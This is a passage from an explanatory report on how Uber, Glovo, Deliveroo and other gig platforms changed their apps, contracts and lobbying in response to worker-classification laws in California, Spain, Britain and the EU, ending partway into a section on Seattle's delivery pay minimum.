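The Washington Post reported on January 6, 2020, that the changes came from an internal effort called Project Luigi. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's summary of the report, the project aimed to give drivers enough autonomy that Uber could credibly claim not to supervise them. Bradley Tusk, an Uber investor, told the Post that without the claim that drivers work on their own, Uber had "no argument on their worker classification." Tusk was not speaking for Uber, but as an investor he had little reason to make it look bad.

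Uber openly connected the redesign to the law. Its spokesperson said the company was confident that it already classified drivers correctly and that the new app would strengthen their independence, according to PYMNTS's *Uber said to launch secret app for CA drivers to skirt AB5*. Uber and its critics therefore disagreed less about why the app changed than about whether drivers had already been independent. Axios' *Uber rolls out changes to California ride-hailing in wake of new law* (2020) more neutrally described the changes as giving drivers more autonomy "in practice and appearance." People at Uber had planned the redesign in advance, and Glovo later tried something similar in Spain.

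### Why the redesign failed in court

On August 10, 2020, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying drivers as contractors while the case continued. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions* (2020) relies only on condition B. The judge found it obvious that drivers were central to a ride-hailing business. In a footnote, he said Uber's recent changes might bear on the other two conditions but did not affect condition B.

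Uber had argued that it was a technology company whose real employees worked on the app, so driving was outside its usual business. The judge called this circular, because any company could define its business by the people it chose to call employees. He also found it striking that Uber claimed AB5 did not apply to it while arguing in federal court that the law unfairly targeted companies like itself.

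The appeals court agreed in October after considering the fare multiplier and the Drive Pass, a subscription that gave drivers a certain number of trip requests a week without a per-ride fee. The multiplier worked only within limits that Uber set. The Drive Pass was potentially more important, because a company that sells subscriptions depends less directly on completed rides. But Uber had not shown that the passes were a significant part of its business or that any driver used them exclusively. The state also argued that the Drive Pass encouraged drivers to accept every trip, the opposite of what Uber needed to show, because requests they declined still counted toward the pass.

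The redesign addressed the conditions that were easiest to change through software. Uber could show drivers a destination or drop a penalty within weeks, but it could not make driving incidental to its business without giving up most of that business. Loosening control over workers helps a company under the federal test of worker status, but under the ABC test a company can fully meet the condition on control and still fail condition B, which requires the work to fall outside its usual business.

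Both courts decided that the state would probably win, which was enough for a temporary order but was not a final finding that Uber had broken the law. The appeals court had suspended that order in August, on condition that both chief executives swear they had plans to comply if the companies lost the appeal and the upcoming vote. Uber therefore did not have to treat its California drivers as employees before the election.

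### Proposition 22

Proposition 22 was a ballot measure that made app-based drivers independent contractors if certain conditions were met. Terp writes in *The Many-Headed Hydra of App-Based Driver Classification* that Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Postmates and other companies led and funded the campaign for it, and calls the campaign a last-ditch effort to "buy a loophole." The campaign told voters that the measure would preserve the flexible hours drivers valued. Uber and Lyft also warned that they would have to cut the number of drivers and raise prices if the measure failed.

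The companies spent about $200 million on advertising and labor groups about $19 million, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. The companies' spending was high for a ballot measure, but Business Insider cites a 2019 estimate by Barclays analysts that the exemption would save Uber up to $500 million a year. At that rate, Uber alone would have recovered the companies' combined spending in about five months. Even if the true savings were much smaller than this upper limit, the campaign would have paid for itself fairly quickly.

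After the app redesign failed in court, Uber and its allies changed the rule through Proposition 22, which California voters approved on November 3, 2020. Only companies that can afford such a campaign, in a place where voters can override the legislature, have that option.

### Taking the features back

In April 2021 Uber told California drivers that it was removing the fare multiplier and bringing back set prices for riders. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) gives the company's reasons:

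- Rider cancellations had risen 117 percent over the previous year.
- In recent months, 80 percent of riders matched with a driver who charged more than the standard fare had declined and not requested another Uber.
- Price ranges had caused a "substantial decrease" in trip requests.
- In a May update, Uber added that pickup times had risen 56 percent.

These problems are plausible consequences of the redesign. When a nearby driver declines a trip, the request may go to someone farther away, and a rider who has waited a while for an expensive car may well cancel. But the figures are Uber's own, and they cover a year in which the pandemic changed how many people wanted to travel and how many wanted to drive. Uber did not say what percentage of riders declined trips at the standard fare, so it is difficult to know how much of the 80 percent was due to the multiplier. Uber's post also doesn't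 compare cancellations and pickup times in California with those in other states, which didn't have the features, though that would have been much stronger evidence.

On May 18 Uber also restricted the trip information it had introduced in December 2019. Drivers could now see the fare, destination and distance only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Cancellations counted as refusals, and going offline did not reset the count. A driver who had turned down ten trips in a row would have to accept five without these details to get them back. Uber was now penalizing refusals by withholding information, rather than through the rewards program as it had before.

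The return of set prices also meant that drivers' earnings no longer depended on what riders paid. Uber gives the example of a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco. Under the 2020 system, the rider paid $19.10, Uber took 25 percent and the driver kept $14.33. Under the new system, the driver still earned $14.33 and Uber kept the rest of the rider's price. If Uber charged $24, it would keep $9.67, or about 40 percent. If it charged $17, it would keep $2.67. Uber was right that this was not a cut in drivers' rates, but drivers had lost the fixed share of the fare that the company had introduced to show that riders were paying them.

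### Law or reliability

The timing suggests that the law was the main reason for the redesign. Uber introduced the features in one state just before a new employment test took effect there, cited them in court as proof that drivers were independent, and withdrew or restricted them within seven months of winning an exemption. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California*, made this connection when it broke the news, reporting that Uber no longer had to worry about proving drivers' independence.

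Uber replied that too many drivers were picking the lucrative trips and declining the rest, which made the service unreliable. This is compatible with the legal explanation. The features could have hurt reliability from the beginning and still been worth keeping while they might help Uber avoid having hundreds of thousands of employees. Once they had no legal value, only the harm to reliability remained. The features Uber kept do give its explanation some support. Drivers who accepted half their requests still saw the destination, and food couriers saw the details of every delivery. Uber would have had less reason to allow this if the features had served only its legal case.

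*Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support* (2021), a Los Angeles Times column, suggests another motive, arguing that Uber gave drivers more control to win their support for Proposition 22. The dates fit this motive too, since the features were in place throughout the campaign. Uber may have wanted both a better case in court and happier drivers. One driver, Tonje Ettesvoll, told the paper that many colleagues who had been enthusiastic about the measure now felt "completely deceived."

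### The pay guarantee

In return for the exemption, Proposition 22 gave drivers a minimum that the company calculates over two weeks:

guaranteed earnings = (1.2 × local minimum wage × active hours) + ($0.30 × miles)

Active time begins when a driver accepts a trip and ends when the driver completes it. It includes the drive to the passenger, unlike trip time under New York's driver rule. New York adjusts its minimum for drivers' unpaid time, while California adds a flat 20 percent. That premium covers waiting time only if drivers are active for at least 83 percent of their logged-in time (1 ÷ 1.2), or 50 minutes of every hour.

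Suppose a driver is logged in for 60 hours over two weeks, is active for 40 of them and drives 800 miles on trips. At the 2020 state minimum wage of $13 for larger employers, the guarantee is $624 for time and $240 for distance. The total of $864 is $14.40 per logged-in hour, which is above the minimum wage before car expenses. At 50 cents a mile, somewhat less than New York's formula allowed in 2019, the 800 miles cost the driver $400, which leaves $7.73 an hour. Driving between trips would reduce hourly earnings further.

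Drivers can earn more than the guarantee. A witness for Lyft testified in 2020 that its drivers had averaged over $20 an hour after car expenses in 2019. If that is right, the guarantee matters mainly to drivers whose earnings are unusually low over a two-week period. The guarantee also gives the companies no reason to lock drivers out of the app, because waiting does not count as active time.

Proposition 22 did not end the state's claims against Uber for violations before it passed. The trial judge had written in August 2020 that it would not, and the claims were still before the courts in 2023, when the California Court of Appeal ruled on another dispute in the litigation (*In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases*). The ABC test remains California's general rule for workers outside the exemptions, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked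 Questions on AB 5*, and the new federal test does not override it.

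## Glovo's free log-in model after Spain's Rider Law

Since August 2021, Spanish law has presumed that food couriers are employees of the platforms they deliver for. Glovo, the country's largest delivery platform, kept most of its couriers self-employed and, like Uber in California, redesigned its app to give them more independence. Couriers could log in at any time, decline orders and choose a price multiplier. In December 2024, facing claims of several hundred million euros and a criminal investigation of its chief executive, Glovo announced that it would employ its couriers.

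### The Rider Law

Royal Decree-Law 9/2021 is known as the Rider Law because Spaniards use the English word "rider" for a courier. It followed a September 2020 Supreme Court ruling that one Glovo courier was an employee. The government negotiated the decree with unions and employers' associations, published it in May 2021 and gave platforms three months to adapt.

The presumption of employment covers people paid to deliver any kind of product, according to the agreed wording in CCOO's *Acuerdo de la Mesa de Diálogo Social*. *Bending the Algorithm* (2025), a case study of Glovo's response, explains that the presumption applies when a platform organizes their work through an algorithm, and that the platform can rebut it.

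The decree also gives works councils, which represent a company's employees, the right to be told the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions or who gets and keeps a job (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2021). Castro Argüelles points out in *La presunción de laboralidad en el ámbito de las plataformas digitales* that this right extends well beyond delivery, unlike the presumption of employment. The right was of little use to couriers whom a platform still treated as self-employed, because they had no works council.

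### From booked hours to free log-in

Before the law, Glovo's couriers booked their hours in advance, and an "excellence score" out of 100 determined who could book first. The score depended on customer feedback, punctuality, how many orders a courier accepted and whether they worked at busy times. New couriers started at 90 with limited hours, and anyone who fell below 50 risked removal. A courier who turned down orders could therefore end up with worse hours, just as an employee might if a manager assigned the shifts.

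Spain accounted for nearly a third of Glovo's activity, so the company ruled out leaving. Its general manager for Spain said in the case study that hiring all its couriers would have raised the cost of each order, and that 80 percent of couriers in a survey preferred to stay freelance. Glovo hired about 2,000 of its roughly 12,000 couriers and told the others to accept a new self-employed model or lose access to the app, according to Brave New Europe's *Glovo riders protest and picket in Barcelona*.

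Glovo's lawyers relied partly on an EU court order about a courier for Yodel, a British parcel company. The court cited four freedoms as signs of self-employment: using substitutes, refusing jobs, working for competitors and choosing one's hours. Glovo built its new app around these freedoms. Its chief executive, Oscar Pierre, said about 40 percent of the company's technology staff spent six months adapting the app.

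| | Before August 2021 | Under free log-in | What Glovo kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Couriers booked slots, with the best scores first | Couriers logged in at any time | Bonuses for rain and rush hours |
| Refusals | Refusing orders lowered the score | No score and no penalty | The choice of which courier to offer an order |
| Price | Glovo set it | Couriers chose a multiplier from 0.7 to 1.3 | The base rate, the distance rate and the multiplier's limits |
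| Monitoring | GPS tracking, training and dress checks | None of these | Location data for matching orders and for customers |

### What the multiplier did to pay

A courier logged in and chose a multiplier, which could change once a day. When a customer placed an order, the app used couriers' locations to find one and calculated the pay:

pay = (base rate + distance + waiting time + rain and rush-hour bonuses) × promotions × multiplier + tip

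If the courier declined, the app offered the order to someone else. A delivery that normally paid €4 paid €2.80 at a multiplier of 0.7 and €5.20 at 1.3.

Couriers said that the app gave most orders to people with low multipliers. One courier who chose 1.3 on the first day made €7 in ten hours, compared with €60 to €80 before. Glovo denied favoring cheaper couriers and blamed a drop in demand, according to Euro Weekly News' *Glovo delivery drivers stage fourth day of protests in Barcelona* (2021). A seasonal dip is unlikely to explain a 90 percent loss, although demand may well have been low because many people leave Barcelona in mid-August. But this is one courier's account of one day, and nobody outside Glovo has published the matching rules. A preference for low multipliers would not be surprising, since Uber openly gave priority to the lowest price when it used a multiplier in California.

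If the couriers were right, the system encouraged them to underbid one another. Suppose ten couriers share 20 orders an hour at €4 each, so that each courier makes €8. One of them lowers the multiplier to 0.9, gets three orders instead of two and makes €10.80. The others then lower theirs, and once everyone is at 0.7, each has two orders again and makes €5.60. If five more couriers log in, average hourly earnings fall to €3.73.

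Those extra couriers cost Glovo almost nothing, because it paid by the order. In New York, the delivery apps limited log-ins because the city had made couriers' waiting time expensive for them. Spain's law depended on how much control the platform had, so Glovo removed its limits.

Glovo also cut the base rate from €2.80 to €1.30, which gave distance and bonuses more weight. It could no longer penalize refusals, so it used prices to influence which orders couriers accepted. One courier reported earning €2.92 for a 4.8-kilometer trip in the August heat with a multiplier of 0.8. At 1.0 he would have earned €3.65. He also had to pay €312 a month in social security contributions, more than he would earn from a hundred such trips.

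After several days of protests in Barcelona, Glovo raised the lowest multiplier to 1.0, so couriers could no longer bid below the company's standard price. The lower base rate and unlimited log-ins remained. The general manager later admitted that "the market is flooded" and that the couriers who used to earn the most had suffered the most. His admission is stronger evidence than the protesters' complaints because he was defending the model. *The food home delivery companies' new free login system*, a study led by the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, also found that free log-in made couriers' work less secure.

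Some couriers wanted to choose their own hours. In BusinessLIVE's *Spain’s casual workers chide gig economy law* (2021), two men in Madrid said they had left Uber Eats for Glovo to avoid fixed-hour contracts. They found less work than they had hoped because Glovo's algorithm favored its contract staff.

### The inspectorate's case and Glovo's defense

Glovo argued that the law created only a presumption of employment and that its new app rebutted that presumption, because couriers decided when to work, which orders to take and what multiplier to charge. The Labor Inspectorate, which enforces Spanish employment law, continued to classify them as employees.

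The inspectorate's reasoning is clearest in the criminal complaint that Barcelona prosecutors filed in June 2024, based on an inspectorate report. According to the complaint, Glovo kept the same working relationship after the courts had rejected it (elDiario.es, *La Fiscalía denuncia al fundador de Glovo*). Couriers still had to register as self-employed and pay their own contributions, which lowered Glovo's costs. The prosecutors cited 18 court judgments and seven earlier demands from the inspectorate (Albalat and Ubieto, 2025, *La investigación judicial contra el fundador de Glovo*). Couriers also bought their own phones and vehicles and had little say over their prices (Ubieto, 2024, *El consejero delegado de Glovo declarará ante el juez*).

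The Supreme Court's 2020 ruling was about a courier under the old system. Couriers' hours and right to refuse orders changed in 2021, so the claim that nothing had changed is too strong. The point about prices is more convincing, because a courier could adjust the pay for an order by at most 30 percent, while Glovo could cut the base rate by more than half on its own.

The sums at stake grew quickly:

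- In September 2022, Labor Minister Yolanda Díaz announced a fine of €79 million, a record at the time according to Tribune's *Spain Is Serious About Stopping Bogus Self-Employment* (2022).
- By July 2024, fines and other demands since 2015 had reached €253 million, and the inspectorate had reclassified 40,889 couriers as employees.
- In January 2025, the inspectorate was registering 60,000 couriers as employees for the previous three years and claiming €266 million in unpaid contributions. With fines, the total could exceed €400 million, according to Ubieto and Albalat (2025), in *La Fiscalía se alinea con Glovo para sacar a los 'riders' personados*.

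These totals probably overlap, and the second includes years before the redesign. Glovo has also contested the contributions claim in court, so some of the findings against the free log-in model are not final.

### Just Eat, Deliveroo and Uber Eats

Just Eat had never relied on self-employed couriers and was the only large delivery platform to support the law. In 2021 it signed an agreement with the main unions that covered wages, vacation and working hours but excluded its subcontracted couriers. It later sued Glovo for €295 million, claiming that Glovo had gained an unfair advantage by misclassifying couriers as self-employed.

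Deliveroo left Spain at the end of 2021. It had more than 3,000 couriers there, according to *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026), but Spain was a small part of its business, so leaving cost it much less than it would have cost Glovo.

Uber Eats first moved its couriers to subcontractors. In August 2022 it told them that they could soon work as freelancers again, according to Brave New Europe's *Uber Eats joins Glovo in abandoning Spain’s Rider’s Law*. Ubieto attributes the reversal to Glovo's defiance of the law. A company that pays employment costs is at a disadvantage if the market leader avoids them, so Uber Eats had a reason to copy Glovo. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms' working conditions, reports that Uber Eats was still using self-employed couriers in October 2025 and that the inspectorate had begun investigating it by then.

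### Why Glovo gave up the model

Glovo announced the change on December 2, 2024, the day before Pierre testified in the criminal investigation. He told the judge that the timing was a coincidence. Glovo's German owner, Delivery Hero, put the cost at about €100 million and said in a statement quoted by Digital Journal that the change would avoid "further legal uncertainties."

The free log-in model had lasted more than three years largely because it saved Glovo money immediately, while back contributions and fines came later. By the inspectorate's figures, the company avoided roughly €89 million a year in contributions. Inspectors had to build their cases city by city, and Glovo could appeal. But the claim for back contributions could cancel out the entire saving, and Glovo faced fines as well.

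*Bending the Algorithm* gives more weight to problems that the redesign itself caused. Free log-in brought in too many couriers, refused orders led to late deliveries, and the protests attracted more attention from regulators. The description of these problems is credible because it draws on extensive interviews with Glovo's managers. Their role in ending the model is less certain, because Uber Eats kept a very similar one for longer. Ubieto reported in 2024 that the ministry had concentrated its inspections on Glovo to make an example of it, while hardly any inspections of Uber had become public. That difference in enforcement better explains why Glovo gave up the model first.

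The government had also reformed the criminal code to allow prison sentences of up to six years for employers who keep workers in false self-employment despite official sanctions. Pierre himself could have faced prison, whereas fines fall on the company and its shareholders. His court date and the largest claims arrived within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Glovo also had no equivalent of the California ballot measure that let Uber keep treating its drivers as independent contractors.

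### Since the change in July 2025

Since July 1, 2025, nobody has been able to work for Glovo in Spain as a self-employed courier. The company hired about 14,000 people directly and also uses couriers from fleet companies. RTVE's *Glovo acuerda con los sindicatos un ERE que afectará a 436 repartidores* (2026) reports the union CCOO's estimate that another 20,000 couriers worked through fleets. Glovo said in March 2026 that it had 21,000 couriers altogether, well below what CCOO's estimate implies, but did not say how many were subcontracted. Unions say that some of the fleets are shell companies.

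As employees, couriers gained sick pay, paid vacation and the right to elect works councils. Fairwork reports that wages in the sector are still barely above the legal minimum and that many contracts are part-time because orders are concentrated at mealtimes. Some couriers preferred self-employment, which let them work more hours.

Surplus couriers now cost Glovo money. In March 2026 the company announced plans to dismiss 750 of them in about 60 cities. In a letter to the couriers, it called its current delivery model inefficient, especially in small and medium-sized towns (Ubieto, *Glovo inicia un ero per acomiadar 750 repartidors a Espanya*, 2026). Couriers suspected that Glovo had already been using disciplinary dismissals to shrink its workforce without paying severance, according to El Periódico's *Glovo inicia un ere para despedir a 750 repartidores en España* (2026). After a strike,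 Glovo and the unions agreed in May on 436 dismissals, with severance of 37 to 42 days' pay per year worked. Couriers in Vigo called another strike for two weekends that autumn over pay and conditions, according to El Español's *Huelga de los trabajadores de Glovo en Vigo para reclamar mejoras laborales* (2026).

Glovo co-founder Sacha Michaud now wants every platform to follow the same rules and hopes the EU directive will spread them across Europe, he said in El Periódico's *Michaud (Glovo) a Yolanda Díaz* (2026).

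Pierre's lawyers asked the court in July 2026 to drop the criminal case and accused the inspectorate of bias, according to Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026). They say Glovo answered every demand from the inspectors and violated no labor rights, according to El Periódico's *La Fiscalía pide juzgar al jefe de Glovo por un delito* (2026). Público's *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo* (2026) reports that the judge sided with the prosecutors in September, leaving one step before a trial.

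## Substitution clauses and fleet companies in Europe

Uber and Glovo rebuilt their apps to support the claim that their drivers and couriers were independent. Deliveroo, a British food delivery company, relied mainly on a contract term. In May 2017 it gave its London riders an almost unlimited right to send someone else in their place, and six years later that right helped it win in the UK Supreme Court. Other platforms use fleet companies to engage the couriers, but in both arrangements the platform's software still assigns the orders.

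### Why a substitute matters in British law

British law has a category called "workers" between employees and the self-employed. Workers get the minimum wage and paid vacation but not the full protection of employees. Employees and workers must generally do the work personally, as Taylor Wessing's *Moped courier with a limited right of substitution was a worker* (2021) explains. If a courier may send anyone at all in their place, the company is paying for the delivery, not for that courier's labor.

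The principle goes back to a 1968 judgment. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court rules on true employment status of a contractor* (2018), the judge held that people who are free to send someone else to do their job do not have an employment contract, though a right to delegate occasionally may be compatible with one. Later courts have therefore asked how wide the right is. Ford (2018), in *Pimlico Plumbers cutting the Gordian knot of substitution clauses*, describes one senior judge's view that an unrestricted right rules out personal service, while the effect of a conditional right depends on how restrictive the conditions are. The moped courier in Taylor Wessing's article, who had only a limited right to use a substitute, counted as a worker. A platform that wants to avoid this result has reason to make the right as wide as possible, even if it expects almost nobody to use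 it.

### Deliveroo's new contract

In November 2016 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain asked Deliveroo to recognize it as the representative of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Deliveroo refused, so the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to bargain with a union, but only on behalf of people who are legally workers. Deliveroo sent its riders a new contract twelve days before the hearing began on May 23, 2017, according to the committee's *Decision on whether to accept the application* (2017).

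The new contract let riders hand over all or part of a job without asking Deliveroo. They could choose anyone except people Deliveroo had removed for a serious breach, or people who had done something as a substitute that would have justified removal. The rider paid the substitute and was responsible for the substitute's mistakes. Deliveroo told riders they "still" had this right, so some version of it must have existed before. But the committee found that the earlier contract involved much more control, including strict uniform rules and "a different attitude to substitutes." Both sides agreed that the committee should judge the riders' status by the new contract.

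None of this affected how the app assigned orders. It offered each one to the rider closest to the restaurant, who had three minutes to accept. A substitute used the rider's phone or password, and Deliveroo did not know who was making the delivery.

The committee could not see why any rider would want a substitute. Riders could already log in when they liked and decline any order, so a rider who wanted a day off could stay offline. Deliveroo also interviewed and trained its riders and paid for criminal record checks, which made little sense if a stranger could take over the account. The union's lawyer argued that the right to substitute did not really exist. Deliveroo's lawyer did not concede that the company had written the clause to defeat the union, but he argued that its motive was irrelevant even if it had.

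Very few riders used substitutes. In Deliveroo's own survey, 14 of the 65 riders who answered (22 percent) had either used one or knew another rider who had. The share who had used one themselves was probably well below that, since several riders may have known the same person. One rider who testified for Deliveroo, Asim Munir, regularly lent his account to a friend and kept 15 to 20 percent of the fee, or 56 to 75 pence of the usual £3.75. Deliveroo also described a rider who accepted an order in a café, decided to stay and talk to his wife, and handed his phone to a colleague. The committee found this a little surprising but said that even a staged handover showed what riders were able to do.

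Those few examples were enough to convince the committee that the right was genuine. British tribunals look at what people do in practice so that companies cannot rely on sham clauses, but a right can be genuine even if nobody exercises it. The committee called its finding "fatal" to the union's claim and saw no need to examine the rest of the relationship in detail.

Uber needed to meet all three conditions of California's ABC test and failed on the one it could not change through software. In Britain the union had to prove its case, and Deliveroo could win by showing that one requirement, personal service, was not met. The timing suggests that Deliveroo rewrote the contract for this reason, although the committee made no finding on motive.

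### The Supreme Court judgment

The union could challenge the decision only under the right to form and join trade unions in Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. That right applies only to people in an employment relationship, which the convention defines separately from British law. On November 21, 2023, the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the union. The court's summary, *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), describes the right to appoint a substitute as "virtually unfettered" and, on its face, "totally inconsistent" with an employment relationship. The court also relied on riders' freedom to refuse orders and work for competitors, but Countouris (2024), in *Not Delivering*, identifies the finding on substitution as fatal to the claim.

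The judgment is hard to reconcile with how most riders worked. Under Article 11, courts are supposed to look mainly at the facts of the work, whatever the contract calls it, and nearly all riders made their own deliveries. The Supreme Court answered that the committee had scrutinized those facts and was entitled to conclude that the contract reflected them. This is a fair answer to the claim that the substitution clause was a sham, but a less satisfying one for riders who never used a substitute and still lost the chance of union recognition because they were allowed to use one.

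### Rented accounts

The clause also left Deliveroo unable to tell who was delivering its food, which the committee said could harm its reputation and cause trouble with regulators. Deliveroo had taken on very few new riders in Camden since the start of 2017, to avoid having too many. This made existing accounts valuable to people who couldn't open their own, including those with no right to work in the country.

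British employers had to check that their employees could work legally but had no such duty toward self-employed people, according to a Home Office paper on the UK Parliament website. Deliveroo's contract made riders responsible for ensuring that their substitutes had the right to work. The Caterer reports that in March 2024 The i newspaper found a growing black market in which people rented rider profiles. Some of the renters were in the country illegally, and others would have failed a criminal record check.

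It is unclear how common this was. *Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats agree to extra checks* (Duncan, 2024) reports that 42 percent of the riders an enforcement team stopped over six days in April 2023 were working illegally. That probably overstates the share among all riders, because enforcement teams tend to go where they expect to find offenses. The government spoke of a "small minority."

In spring 2024 Deliveroo voluntarily began registering substitutes and checking their right to work, and Uber Eats and Just Eat promised to tighten their own procedures, according to the Home Office's *Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats to enhance security checks*. Ministers called the companies back on June 30, 2025, and obtained stronger commitments (the Home Office's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*). Within 90 days, Deliveroo and Uber Eats would expand their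 identity checks and Just Eat would check riders daily instead of monthly, according to LBC's *Food delivery firms tighten measures*. The next month the government agreed to give the companies the locations of asylum hotels to help them find accounts being shared nearby. Most asylum seekers may not work during their first year. The Home Office's *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* adds that riders caught sharing accounts with people who may not work would be suspended.

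Parliament then extended the rules on right-to-work checks. Since October 1, 2026, they have covered companies that use gig workers and subcontractors, according to EIN's *Government announces new Right to Work and Right to Rent measures* (2026). Mondaq's *Employer Right To Work Checks* explains that if a rider sends a substitute who may not work in the country, the platform can face a penalty even though it has no contract with the substitute. The maximum penalty is £60,000 per person.

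Lewis Silkin's *Preventing illegal working and right to work checks* (2026) describes how a company can protect itself under the government's draft code:

- It must check each substitute's right to work itself and cannot leave this to the rider.
- The substitute may not start before the company has completed the check.
- The company must keep verifying that the person working is the one it checked, for example with face scans. If it repeats these checks at set intervals, it must do so at least once in any 24-hour period of activity.

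Lewis Silkin's *Employer's Guide To Right To Work Checks* (2026) reports that an arrangement from before October 1 is not covered by the new scheme merely because the work continues. Long-standing riders may therefore remain outside the scheme until their contracts change, although the platforms' voluntary checks still apply to them.

These rules target illegal working and do not change employment law. Even so, DLA Piper's *Right to work compliance expands beyond employees* advises businesses to consider how the checks affect misclassification. In 2017 the committee stressed that riders needed no approval to use a substitute and that Deliveroo did not police whom they chose. A rider must now register a substitute and wait for the company to check that person, so the right looks more like the conditional kind that can be compatible with worker status. Platforms can reply that riders are still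 free to choose anyone who may legally work. That reply has some force because the condition comes from immigration law, not from a company's wish to supervise its riders.

### Fleet companies

Munir held the account, someone else did the deliveries, and Munir took a cut. Fleet companies do the same thing on a larger scale, usually with the platform's agreement.

| | Substitute | Fleet courier |
|---|---|---|
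| Who finds the courier | The account holder | The fleet company |
| Who pays the courier | The account holder | The fleet company |
| Who is responsible for the courier under the contracts | The account holder | The fleet company |
| Who assigns the orders | The platform's app | The platform's app |

A fleet company may have little influence over how many orders its couriers receive. Suppose the platform pays it €6 per delivery, and a courier costs it €15 an hour in wages and social security contributions. At three deliveries an hour, the company earns €18 and has €3 left for its other costs. At two, it earns €12 and loses €3. It can avoid that loss by paying the courier €5 per delivery instead of an hourly wage. It then keeps €1 of each fee, but the courier earns only €10 an hour at two deliveries an hour. It can also underreport hours or fail to pay contributions. The platform pays only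 for completed deliveries, so it has little reason to care how long couriers wait.

Pyszne.pl, Just Eat's Polish brand, planned to close its direct employment service by August 2026 and move its couriers to subcontractors, according to Eurofound's *Pyszne.pl Just Eat to end direct employment in Poland* (2026). The trade union Konfederacja Pracy says that subcontractors pay couriers only per delivery and deduct administrative fees. The union opposes the plan and has reason to emphasize the worst contracts, but one would expect such terms from a company that earns money only when its couriers deliver.

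Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, sees the plan as part of Just Eat's wider move away from direct employment in Europe, which makes the plan harder to attribute to any one law. Just Eat announced it before the Polish government published its bill on platform work, and employing couriers directly may have cost too much. The link to a rule is clearer in Spain, where Uber Eats moved its couriers to subcontractors after the Rider Law.

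Couriers with employee status can still go unpaid if the fleet that employs them runs out of money. When the fleet is the legal employer and owes wages or contributions, the courier and the state must first pursue the fleet, which may have few assets. Spanish unions claim that some of Glovo's fleets are shell companies. If they are, couriers and the state may struggle to recover what they are owed.

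### The EU directive on intermediaries

The Platform Work Directive applies whether or not a platform uses an intermediary, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*. But its presumption of employment covers the relationship between the platform and the person doing the work. For people who work through intermediaries, the directive instead requires equal treatment and lets member states choose how to provide it, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). One option is joint and several liability, which would let a courier claim all of an unpaid wage from either the fleet company or the platform.

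That choice matters more for fleet couriers than the presumption does. A courier whom a fleet openly employs already has an employer but needs someone who can pay. If a country makes platforms liable, they also have a reason to check that their fleets pay properly. Without that liability, a platform could respond to the directive by moving its self-employed couriers to fleets.

The presumption also does not cover tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a member state extends it to them, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). Unpaid social security contributions made up a large part of the claims against Glovo, so a country that adopts only the minimum may put much less financial pressure on platforms than Spain did. The presumption applies to contracts that already existed on December 2, 2026 only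 from that date, though according to Legal 500, workers can still bring claims about earlier periods under existing law.

Substitution clauses should be less useful under the directive than in Britain, because the directive gives what happens in practice priority over the contract. They may still have some value, because national authorities must take account of EU case law. The EU court treated the freedom to use substitutes as a sign of self-employment in its order about a Yodel courier, which Glovo relied on.

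Poland's bill, published on August 6, 2026, would go further than the directive by extending the presumption of employment to intermediaries. A fleet that paid couriers by the delivery and called them self-employed would have to prove it. The labor inspectorate could start a case at a courier's request or after its own inspection. This would address the practice that Konfederacja Pracy describes, but couriers who won a case against a fleet could recover only what it was able to pay.

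Most countries have yet to make these choices. Four met the deadline (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia), and about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, according to 444.hu. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, Human Rights Watch reported.

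Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, did not consider the delays especially serious, since several countries had recently held elections or were about to. She was more worried that the Czech bill could be a Trojan horse for weakening labor protections in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

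Delay also hurts couriers. France's labor minister has admitted that the country will miss the directive's deadline. Food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, according to a survey of more than 1,000 couriers cited by Human Rights Watch. The European Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a separate directive on whistleblowers.

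## Customer fees and threats to leave in Seattle and Minneapolis

A platform that faces higher labor costs can also charge customers more or threaten to leave. When Seattle set a minimum payment to workers for each delivery in January 2024, DoorDash and Uber Eats added about $5 to every order and told customers that local regulation was the reason. Two months later, Uber and Lyft announced that they would leave Minneapolis over its minimum pay for drivers, and by the end of May the state had replaced the city's rates with lower ones.

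### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

The city council passed the ordinance 9–0 in 2022, according to Seattle City Council's *An Ordinance relating to app-based worker labor standards* (2022). Since January 13, 2024, platforms have owed a courier the larger of two amounts for each job:

minimum pay = (per-minute rate × minutes) + (per-mile rate × miles), or a flat minimum per job

The 2024 rates were $0.44 a minute and $0.74 a mile, with a flat minimum of $5, so a 20-minute, 4-mile delivery paid at least $11.76. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance* lists the 2026 rates as $0.47 and $0.80, at which the same delivery pays at least $12.60. Tips and bonuses don't count toward the minimum.

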